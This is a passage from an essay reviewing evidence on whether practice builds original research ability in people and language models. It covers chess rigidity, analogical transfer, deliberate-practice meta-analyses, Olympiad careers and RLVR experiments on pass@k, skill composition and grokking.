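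Crooks and McNeil's most practised students were the least flexible, but they had repeated a single method. Grandmasters, who were the most flexible of the chess players, have seen a great many. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the best players knew the rarer pattern well enough to think of it during the few seconds they kept looking. Grandmasters may also have been more talented to begin with, which this experiment could not rule out.

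An earlier chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, suggests that a little variety may not be enough. Most of his players missed two short solutions because a familiar long one also worked. Half of them then practised one short solution, and half practised the other. Afterwards, each group found the solution it had practised but still missed the other.

### Knowing a solution and noticing that it applies

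In other experiments, people failed to think of the knowledge they needed, rather than thinking of the wrong knowledge as in the Einstellung effect. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

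Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. When the researchers suggested using the story, 76% of its readers found all or part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of people who had not read a story.

A later experiment tested whether people would make the connection on their own. Participants memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 people who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 solved it, and probably only one of them had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so the difference was in noticing that it applied.

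A simpler version without the irrelevant stories gave less extreme results. About 40% of participants found the solution without a hint, and about 76% had found it after one. Pedone et al. (2001) summarised this line of work and put the typical success rate at 10% without a story and 30% with one, with about another 50% succeeding after a hint. Part of the difficulty is how different the two problems' fields are. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in statistics or programming often use one worked example to solve another problem in the same subject, but people do this much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

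Whether people see the problem or the clue first may also matter. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a problem used analogous clues they came across later, without being told to. But Gick and Holyoak had also tried giving the problem before the story, and it made no difference. They used only one target problem, so they were cautious about generalising their results.

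These experiments are relevant to the recombination hypothesis because many discoveries consist of noticing that a method from one field solves a problem in another. Participants could easily apply the method once they saw that it was relevant, but they had trouble seeing this. Gick and Holyoak point out that someone with three stories in mind can test each one, but nobody can test everything they know. A machine that makes thousands of attempts can get much further by trial and error. So even if models were as bad as people at noticing analogies, they might still find many of them, provided there was a way to check which attempts had succeeded.

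### Does training raise general ability?

People often fail to apply the right story to the next problem, so one would not expect chess lessons to help much with arithmetic. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, who also worked on the chess studies, pooled experiments on whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory training improve general mental ability or school results. The average gains were small, and smaller still in better-designed studies. When the comparison group did another engaging activity, the gains were close to zero. They concluded that far transfer is extremely rare, as one would expect if expertise consists largely of chunks specific to one subject.

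Other researchers dispute parts of this, including Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann, who reanalysed the music studies and argued that a small benefit remains. More importantly, most of these programmes trained one activity for a few weeks or months, so they are a weak test of the variety hypothesis. Schooling is much longer and more varied. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, with data on more than 600,000 people, estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Some of this gain may come from learning material that intelligence tests cover, and a higher score doesn't show that someone can do original research. But the finding makes it hard to maintain that practice never has broad effects.

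### Varied practice and adaptive expertise

Experiments that vary the practice have found benefits on a smaller scale. In 1978, Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had children toss beanbags at a target. Some practised only from three feet away, and others practised from two and four feet. The second group was more accurate from three feet, although it had never practised at that distance. In a 2008 experiment on anagrams, people who had solved several different scrambles of a word did better on a test scramble than people who had practised that very scramble repeatedly. In a 1983 sequel to the tumour experiments, people who compared two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to solve the tumour problem without a hint than people who had read only one.

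A plausible explanation is that varied examples help people learn what the examples have in common, whereas repetition also teaches irrelevant details. But all three experiments tested fairly near transfer, because the new distance lay between two practised ones, the anagrams had the same answer, and the stories contained the solution the new problem needed. The results support the first step of the variety hypothesis, that variety makes a skill carry further, but not the claim that enough variety leads to new questions or fields.

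In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine expertise from adaptive expertise, which involves a broader kind of flexibility. Routine experts are fast and accurate on familiar kinds of problem. Hatano's standard example was skilled abacus users, who calculate extremely quickly but may not be able to explain the steps. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones when conditions change.

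Hatano and Inagaki thought that adaptive expertise develops when conditions vary, when people can experiment without much risk, and when those around them value understanding above quick results. Training in many environments gives a model varied conditions. But RLVR rewards correct results, so it rewards understanding the method only if that leads to more correct results later. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because a memorised procedure will often fail when tasks vary enough. However, the distinction between routine and adaptive experts doesn't establish how much variety it takes to turn one into the other.

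### How much short tasks can reveal about research

Short experiments are good for isolating causes. People were randomly assigned to solve 40 jar problems or none, so talent is unlikely to explain the difference in rigidity. The tumour experiments separated knowing a solution from noticing that it applies, which would be nearly impossible by observing scientists at work. Studies of careers cover years of real research, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to a lifetime of practice.

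But the experimenters set every task in these experiments and already knew the answers. Participants did not have to decide whether a problem, such as measuring water, was worth solving, and they would have received no credit for inventing a useful new concept. The tasks were also short, whereas a researcher stuck on a problem for months can read, ask colleagues or switch to a better question. Some of these options would help with the failures the experiments found, since a colleague's remark can work like Gick and Holyoak's hint.

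Most of the experiments also tested people soon after practice and gave them no time to learn the new task. Thorndike and Woodworth noted in 1901 that practising one skill might help people learn another faster, even if it didn't directly improve the other skill. Their tests could not detect this. This kind of transfer may matter most in research, where people constantly have to learn things they have never practised.

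## Studies of careers: whether heavy practice predicts original work

Researchers who study careers compare people who ended up practising different amounts. Selection makes these comparisons hard to interpret, because people tend to keep doing what they are good at, and schools, teams and prize committees then pick the best of them. Most disputes about these studies concern how much of the result comes from practice and how much from selection.

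### Violinists and their hours

The modern debate began when Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer argued, in *The role of deliberate practice in the acquisition of expert performance* (1993), that experts differ mainly in how much deliberate practice they have done, meaning structured activities designed to improve performance. They asked 30 violin students in West Berlin to estimate how many hours a week they had practised alone each year since they took up the instrument. By age 20, the ten best students had accumulated an average of more than 10,000 hours, ten good ones about 7,800, and ten who would probably become music teachers about 4,600. This study inspired the popular 10,000-hour rule, and presumably the number in Sutskever's story.

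However, all 30 students had already won places at a music academy. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes the objection that studying only experts removes most of the variation in ability, so ability can look irrelevant even if it matters a great deal.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies of people at all levels of skill. Practice explained 12% of the variance in performance overall, but the share varied widely by domain.

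| Domain | Variance explained by practice | Estimates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 28 | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | less than 1% | 7 | 321 |

The variance explained is the square of the correlation, so 12% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35. We would expect someone who practised one standard deviation more than average to perform about a third of a standard deviation better than average. Practice can be necessary even when it explains little of the variance. If every surgeon in a study had practised for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could operate without it.

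Research is a profession, but the figure for professions comes from only seven estimates, so the pattern across kinds of task is probably more informative. Macnamara and colleagues predicted that practice would matter more in more predictable activities. It explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. Research is surely among the less predictable activities.

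Memory may also inflate the results. Practice explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when people or computers logged the hours as they happened. In the Berlin study, the interviewers may have known which students were the best. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, hiding each student's group from the interviewers and its purpose from the students. The effect of practice was still substantial but much smaller than in Berlin, and the hours no longer matched the ranking of the three groups.

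Ericsson's main reply to such analyses was that they count the wrong hours. In a commentary on a later meta-analysis of sports, Ericsson (2016) complained that it left out two estimates of individual training led by a coach, which correlated at 0.87 and 0.92 with athletes' level of performance and would correspond to 76% and 85% of the variance. Good feedback plausibly makes an hour of practice worth more. But the Berlin study itself had counted all solitary practice, whoever designed it. When Macnamara and Maitra asked separately about practice designed by a teacher, it predicted performance no better.

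Even if researchers counted the right hours, they still wouldn't know whether practice leads to skill or skill leads to practice, because children who improve quickly have more reason to continue. People also seem to learn at very different rates. Macnamara and colleagues cite a study in which some chess players reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice and others needed more than 23,000. Nearly all this research measures how well people perform a known task, and a violinist can play a concerto superbly without composing anything.

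### Early specialists and future laureates

Güllich, Barth and colleagues' (2025) review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, pools 19 datasets on 34,839 leading scientists, composers, athletes, chess players and others, including some whose achievement was original work. Young people and less exceptional adults usually did better if they had practised their own discipline more, but among the best adults this pattern reversed. For example, world-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes and practised it less, but had practised other sports more.

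For science, the review compares Nobel laureates with people who came close. Compared with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award, 45 German laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students, took longer to get their first professorship, and had more experience of other disciplines. A larger comparison, of 510 laureates with 2,900 scientists honoured by the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences, found that laureates had more pursuits outside science, such as music, art and crafts. In physics and chemistry, future laureates ranked lower in citations in their early years than nominees who never won.

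Laureates had broader experience than runners-up by 0.58 standard deviations on average. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen laureate would have broader experience than a randomly chosen runner-up about 66% of the time. The true difference may be smaller, because famous people have more biographers to record their hobbies.

The review also reports that early and later stars are nearly 90% different people. In sport, 82% of juniors who competed internationally never did so as adults, and 72% of adults who competed internationally had not done so as juniors. Only about 12% of everyone who reached that level at either age reached it at both. Yet international juniors were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to compete internationally as adults. Both can be true because more than 99% of young athletes never compete internationally as juniors, so even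 a tiny success rate among them produces most of the adult international athletes.

A more serious objection is Berkson's paradox, in which the way people enter a sample creates a negative relationship that doesn't exist in the population. Alex Dimakis raised it in a post quoted on bubbles.town. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), called the negative slope among elites "the mechanical consequence of selection".

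To illustrate this, suppose every scientist rolls one die for early success and another for later achievement, and a committee considers only people whose total is at least 10. The two rolls are unrelated. But among the people considered, those who rolled a 4 for later achievement all rolled a 6 for early success, those who rolled a 5 averaged 5.5, and those who rolled a 6 averaged 5. The greatest achievers seem to have started more slowly only because people with lower later achievement needed more early success to be considered.

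Güllich and colleagues considered two other statistical effects, a narrow range of scores and the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones, and replied that neither would turn a positive relationship negative. That doesn't answer the dice example. But the example works only because the committee looks at both dice. If it looked only at later achievement, the people it chose would show no relationship. Early success plausibly helps scientists get nominated or win national prizes, so selection could distort the results for laureates. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports that selection alone can also weaken or reverse relationships in chess and athletics, depending on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

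The comparison also leaves out people who practised several disciplines and achieved little. Broad practice could produce more failures as well as more laureates. Then the laureates would have broader backgrounds than the runners-up, even if most students would do better to specialise.

### From Olympiad medals to research

The closest human test of whether contest skill goes with research ability comes from mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants work quickly and alone, without books, on six problems that are known to have solutions and are worth seven points each. In these respects the contest is unlike research but quite like the tasks on which models practise.

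The average contestant scored 16 out of 42, and 22% of contestants later earned a PhD in mathematics. After adjusting for country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the two hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the others. Agarwal and Gaule also compared gold medallists who had earned a mathematics PhD with all PhD graduates of the ten leading mathematics departments. The medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. Only a handful of contestants won one, so the fifty-fold estimate is imprecise, and the medal's age limit of 40 favours people who develop early.

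*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) widened the comparison to 126 major prizes in mathematics, science and engineering. About one in 56 gold medallists from the mathematics contest had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 people with an undergraduate degree from Caltech, the most successful university in the study. Former contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, so the link extends beyond the contest's subject. But people who had never taken part won about 87% of the mathematics prizes. As in sport, early success greatly raises a person's chances of reaching the top, but most people who get there did not have it.

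The scores reflect both ability and practice, and Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate them. They did test whether a medal itself helps contestants' later careers. In their online appendix (2020), contestants who narrowly earned a medal, or a better one, were 1.4 percentage points more likely to get a PhD than those who narrowly missed, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The estimates show no sign that the medal matters much, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

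Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% less than those from high-income countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule consider the possibility that contestants from low-income countries had trained harder, in which case the same score would reflect less ability. That would suggest that skill gained through drilling helps less in research than ability does. But they point out that rich countries probably have better training camps, and weak universities or a need to earn money could also explain the gap.

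The Olympiad studies therefore count against the idea that contest skill in people is separate from or opposed to research ability. They don't show that contest practice produces research ability, because a teenager who learns mathematics unusually fast will probably do well in both contests and research.

### Productivity, entrenchment and outsiders

If practice improves research taste, a larger share of a person's later work should be important. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied scientists, composers and other creators and found that the number of important works rises roughly in proportion to the total, which he called the equal-odds rule. Under this rule, experience does little to improve the odds for each work. If each paper has a 2% chance of being important, a scientist who writes 50 has a 64% chance of at least one success, which could come at any point in their career.

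The rule describes averages, and researchers disagree about how well it fits individuals. Selection probably strengthens the evidence for the rule, because people whose work keeps failing tend to leave, which should raise the share of successes over time. But researchers could be improving even if their share of successes stays constant, if they attempt harder problems as they gain experience.

Simonton also studied 911 operas by 59 composers. According to Güllich and colleagues' summary, operas were more successful when their composers had written more music across all genres, and less successful when they had already written more operas of the same genre. The study included about 15 operas per composer on average, so differences in talent affect this result less than they affect a comparison of laureates with runners-up. But composers who stayed with one genre might also have had less success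 when it went out of fashion.

The same review describes a study by Liu and colleagues of hot streaks, or runs of unusually influential work, among 20,040 scientists and several thousand artists and film directors. Hot streaks usually followed several years of work on other subjects or in other styles. Because the study compared periods within each person's career, differences in talent are a less likely explanation. But scientists may change subject because they have already noticed something promising, in which case the idea led to the variety in their work.

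The management scholar Erik Dane proposed in 2010 that expertise can cause cognitive entrenchment, in which people's understanding of their field becomes so stable that they struggle to adapt or to think of very different ideas. He argued that experts can avoid this if they work in changing conditions or keep paying attention to other fields. His account would fit both the rigid students in the water-jar experiment and the flexible grandmasters. But Dane's article is theoretical and relies mostly on other people's experiments, and people who choose changeable work may already have been more flexible.

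Outsiders to a field may avoid its habits altogether. In 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani published a study of 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part. The further a solver's field was from the problem's, the more likely they were to win.

Two kinds of selection help to explain this. Companies had usually tried to solve the problems themselves first, which removed many that specialists could handle. Solvers also chose which problems to attempt, and an outsider would probably try one only after thinking of a promising method. Many of these outsiders were experts in another subject, so they did not lack practice. The result fits the recombination hypothesis well, although the companies, not the solvers, supplied the questions.

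### How far this carries to models

A model practises far more than any person. A person who spends an hour on each problem can do 10,000 problems in 10,000 hours, whereas the model in the MiMo report practised on about 120,000 coding environments, and developers usually have a model attempt each task many times. No study of people covers this much practice, so we can't infer much about its effects from the benefits and rigidity that psychologists have found.

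Models also start with much broader reading. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. NVIDIA's 20 trillion tokens are more than 5,000 times as much. So for almost any problem, a model has read about the distant field a successful outsider might have come from. However, InnoCentive's solvers had usually worked in their own fields, and some of the laureates' breadth also came from work, so reading may not be an adequate substitute for working in a field.

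Güllich and colleagues offer three possible reasons why breadth helps people:

- Trying several disciplines helps people to find the one that suits them.
- Spending less time on one discipline lowers the risk of burnout, injury or getting stuck in work they no longer enjoy.
- Varied learning makes people better learners, who adapt more easily and recognise more patterns.

The first explanation hardly applies to a model, which doesn't have to choose one career, and the second doesn't apply because a model doesn't get tired or injured. Only the benefit to learning would support the variety hypothesis for models. If the other two explanations account for most of the laureates' advantage, adding environments would not give models the same advantage.

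Copying also weakens the human trade-off between depth and breadth. A violinist cannot pass on 10,000 hours of skill to a physicist, but NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and used them to train one main model. A company can also run thousands of copies at once. Under the equal-odds rule, that should produce more important ideas, though someone still has to identify them. But the copies would have much the same habits, whereas the scientists on InnoCentive had different educations and careers, so even ten thousand copies of one model may offer less variety than a much smaller group of people.

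People still seem to learn more from each example. SF thought of treating digits as running times after only five days, while a model gets at most one bit of information from each pass-or-fail result. The gap is smaller than this comparison suggests, because a model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights. But the gap could matter a great deal for opening new fields, which have few examples to learn from.

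The Olympiad results are the easiest to misapply to AI systems. A high score suggests research ability in people partly because contestants have had limited time to train, so the score also reflects how quickly they learn. A model that has practised on nearly every published contest problem may match a gold medallist's score without the other abilities that make the score a good predictor in people.

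Models are easier to study than people in one respect, though. Researchers can give two copies of a base model different practice, knowing that both started with identical abilities. Comparisons of violinists, laureates or medallists cannot guarantee an equal start.

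## Training experiments: new skills or sharper old ones

The simplest comparison is between a model after practice and a copy of it from before. If the practised model solves problems that the copy can't, practice has added something. It is hard to establish what the copy can't do, because a model that fails a problem once may solve it on the fiftieth attempt. Researchers therefore compare the two models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, using a large k.

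### What pass@k can test

For a set of $N$ problems, where a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the expected score is the average over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves the easy problem 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. Practice raises the rate on the easy problem to 90% but lowers the rate on the hard one to zero.

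| Attempts per problem | Base model | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The practised model looks almost three times as good as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model is ahead when each gets eight or more. Wang and colleagues explain that such crossings occur because practice makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. If practice had only added abilities, the practised model would stay ahead however many attempts both models got.

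Even 128 failures in a row can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem, and with unlimited attempts random typing would eventually produce a proof. Whether a skill counts as new can therefore depend on $k$, the number of attempts allowed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, practice raises the success rate on each step of a five-step problem from 30% to 70%, which raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. With 128 attempts, the base model has only a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once, so the skill will usually look new. With 1,024 attempts the chance is 92%, and the skill will usually look like an old one that practice sharpened.

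### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 that other teams had trained. The six problem sets ranged from primary-school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers also tested programming and questions about images.

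In all three areas, the practised models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its practised version at 128 attempts. On AIME, practised models began with a lead of nearly 30 points and still fell behind. The base models could also solve almost every AIME problem that their practised versions could.

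When Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results. After practice, the models' success rate with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the base model's with 256. So practice hadn't even made the models reliable on most of the problems they could already solve.

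Lucky guesses could explain part of the pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. A base model's answers vary more, so it has more chances to guess correctly. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model had solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 word problems, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. The AIME sample is tiny, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

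Their evidence that the solutions themselves were not new is weaker. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probabilities on average. The practised model's solutions were among those with the lowest perplexity under the base model. But this check covered only two AIME problems, and an average can hide a rare step. In a 1,000-token solution, one crucial token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

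Training a small model to imitate solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did raise its scores at every number of attempts, and it solved problems that its base model could not. Yue and colleagues contrast this with RLVR, but DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning. The methods new to the small model could have come from DeepSeek-R1's larger base model or from that reinforcement learning, and the comparison can't separate the two.

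### Similar gains without training

If practice only sharpens a model, sampling differently from the base model should give the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sampled each answer $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the answer's probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This favours the answers that were already most likely.

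Suppose a model normally chooses one opening 40% of the time, which leads to a single answer, and another 60% of the time, which leads to three different answers with an overall probability of 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, Karan and Du's method squares the probability of each complete answer. The weights become 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the model chooses the first opening 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens one token at a time. The weights would then be $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$, and the model would choose the first opening only 31% of the time, because this method doesn't take account of where each opening leads.

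There are too many possible answers to calculate these weights exactly, so the method approximates them. The model writes a passage, the program picks a random point in it, and the model rewrites everything after that point. Without any information about whether either version is correct, the program then keeps or rejects the new one, with odds that depend on the probability the base model assigns to each.

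On a set of competition mathematics problems, three small base models sampled this way nearly matched the same models after RLVR. On programming and general requests, which the RLVR had not covered, they sometimes did better. Their answers also stayed varied, so they did much better than the RLVR models when both were allowed several attempts. The method is slower because the model rewrites each answer many times. Its success means that a large gain in single-attempt scores is poor evidence of a new skill, though it doesn't prove that RLVR works by sharpening, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

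### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that researchers had been looking for new skills on the wrong tests. If a base model can already solve most of a test with enough attempts, practice is unlikely to teach it anything new. Practice then seems only to rerank answers the model could already produce, an impression they call the "reranking illusion". To avoid it, they invented a task that no model could have read about.

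The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeats or putting brackets around each character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does by imitating correct worked examples. After that, it saw only the names. It practised on combinations such as func_2(func_16(x)) and got a reward only if the final string was right. The test used combinations of functions that had not appeared in this practice.

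| Functions in the chain | After practice on single functions | After practice on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 25% | well above 25% |
| 3 | near zero | about 30% |
| 4 | near zero | about 15% |

Before practice, the model solved an average of about 5% of chains of three and 1% of chains of four. Yuan and colleagues report that practice also greatly raised pass@k on hard problems where the starting model had scored near zero even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

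That model predicted single functions correctly about 90% of the time but solved less than a quarter of chains of two. If reliable steps were enough, it should have solved about 81%. It apparently did not routinely work out the inner function and pass the result to the outer one. After practice on chains, most of the remaining mistakes were about what a single function does rather than how the functions fit together.

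The training method mattered as well as the problems. Yuan and colleagues gave another copy of the model the same chains of two, but had it imitate its own correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its score on chains of three rose by less than one percentage point. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* offers a possible explanation from a related experiment. Imitation of this kind produced many shortcuts, often invalid, while reinforcement learning led the model to settle on valid procedures it could reuse.

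The habit carried over to Countdown, a different task in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that knew its basic operations but had practised combining only string functions solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

These results contradict the strict execution hypothesis and fit the recombination hypothesis, since the new skill is a way of combining old ones. But the skill may be less general than the results suggest. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. A chain of four functions is longer than a chain of two, but it has the same structure.

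### Why some models fail to combine their skills

Other experiments give conflicting results about what a model has to practise. Wang and colleagues found that practising single steps was enough for their models to solve some longer problems. The tasks came from four artificial systems of algebra, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube, and the test problems had two to five steps. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

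Practising single steps was not enough for Yuan and colleagues' string functions, and *OMEGA* (2025) found that it was rarely enough for mathematical problems either. Its models practised two skills separately and often scored above 69% on each, but in almost every case they failed when a problem needed both. Their scores also stayed near zero in most settings when a problem needed a different strategy from the one they had practised. A plausible reason for the difference from Wang and colleagues' results is that a chain of algebraic operations looks like ordinary arithmetic, so Wang and colleagues' models already knew how to carry a result forward. The problems in *OMEGA* required models to work out how two methods fit together.

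*Select and Improve* (2026) found that practice on problems that combine skills may not help. Its models learned the individual skills by imitation and then practised on problems with three to five parts. Practice greatly improved performance on the longer problems if the imitation stage had included some two-part examples, but otherwise brought no improvement. *Select and Improve* notes that this finding conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

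How often the model succeeded at the start may explain why the two results differ. Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, which their model sometimes got right. A model that has never combined anything will almost never get a chain of three to five right by chance, so it has almost no successes to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with chains of four string functions. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, even with twice as much training text as a group that first studied examples of combined functions. Those examples brought the second group to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, the second group went from 48% to 61%.

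The order of practice therefore matters for developers. Practising combined tasks also seems to improve the individual skills more than practising individual skills improves performance on combined tasks, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). The paper recommends multi-step tasks wherever a program can check them.

### Practising for longer

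Many experiments stop after a few hundred rounds of training, but skills may need longer to appear. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a model with 1.5 billion weights with prolonged reinforcement learning on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

Simply continuing to train the model didn't work, because its answers became too similar to one another and at one point its programming score dropped sharply. To counter this, NVIDIA sampled more randomly during practice and penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy. Whenever progress stalled or scores fell, NVIDIA replaced the reference with the current model, so that the penalty no longer held the model to its old behaviour. Scores kept improving through most of the eight training runs.

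The final model's average score rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming, 25 in science and 55 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain in puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model had often ignored even on easy puzzles. The model often made little progress on several harder kinds of puzzle, which NVIDIA attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. The scores measure average success on a single attempt, so they leave open whether the starting model would have caught up with more attempts. Still, the gains show that early stagnation can result from the training method rather than from a limit on what practice can teach.

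*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested the limit more directly. It introduced DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems, including some families that the starting models never solved in a large number of attempts. During training, the reward on such a family stayed near zero for a long time, then climbed abruptly until the model solved almost every problem. Researchers call this sudden learning grokking. If every attempt had scored exactly zero, there would have been nothing to reinforce, so rare successes or partial credit must have started the process.

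This is strong evidence that practice can teach a model to solve problems that its base model would not solve in any realistic number of attempts. An experiment that ended during the flat period would have led to the wrong conclusion. But the problems in each family share a method, so once a model finds the method, it can quickly solve the rest. In research, a method that solves one open problem may help with few others.

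### Changing how rare the behaviour is

In most of these experiments, the base model's abilities came from whatever it had read. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed those starting abilities. In one experiment, they trained one copy of each model on a particular movie quote to make it more likely to produce the quote, and trained another copy to avoid it. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only the exact quote.

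| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Made more likely: before → after | Made less likely: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 43% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 29% → 99.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% → 10% | 14% → 98.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8% → 92.5% | 0% → 0% |

A starting rate of a few percent was enough, and a rate well below 1% was usually too low. This agrees with the 2 or 3% that Barber and Denain's interviewees named as a practical minimum. The largest unmodified model learned nothing because it never produced the quote. Even Qwen2-7B showed no progress for about 40 training steps before it improved rapidly.

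Clay and colleagues then tried a denser reward, which gave partial credit for text that was close to the quote, measured by how many characters would have to change. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B ended at nearly 50% instead of 10%. They repeated the comparison on a single AIME problem, using another model to give credit for each of five parts of a known solution. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time. It reached 10% when rewarded only for the final answer and 92% when given credit for the parts. With credit for the parts, it also combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one the researchers had used.

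They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, but their AIME result is less decisive. A model with a success rate of 3.9% has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by the pass@k test, practice sharpened an existing ability. The copy they trained to avoid the correct answer is a better test because it started at zero. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned parts of the solution, but it never gave the right answer. They also trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned anything it could use elsewhere.

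Still, these results explain much of the disagreement between the other studies. Yue and colleagues used problems that base models often solved within a few hundred attempts, and practice on these mainly made success more frequent. Yuan and colleagues chose chains just beyond what their model could do reliably, so it succeeded often enough to learn how to combine functions. When success was too rare, as with direct practice on chains of four, more training alone didn't help. Denser rewards or easier practice tasks can get learning started, which agrees with the theoretical results on step-level rewards.

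However, no single starting rate separates success from failure. When rewarded only for complete success, Qwen2-7B rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quote, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.9% to only 10% on the AIME problem. Reproducing a fixed sentence is much easier than reproducing a chain of reasoning.

### Lost variety after practice

Practice can also reduce the range of problems that a model solves, as it did when pass@256 fell in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list this diversity collapse among the main weaknesses of RLVR. It resembles the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding another. Wang and colleagues describe a related weakness. Because RLVR maximises the average reward, a model can get worse at some problems while its total score rises. In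 their experiments, the model got worse even at some of the single steps it was practising.

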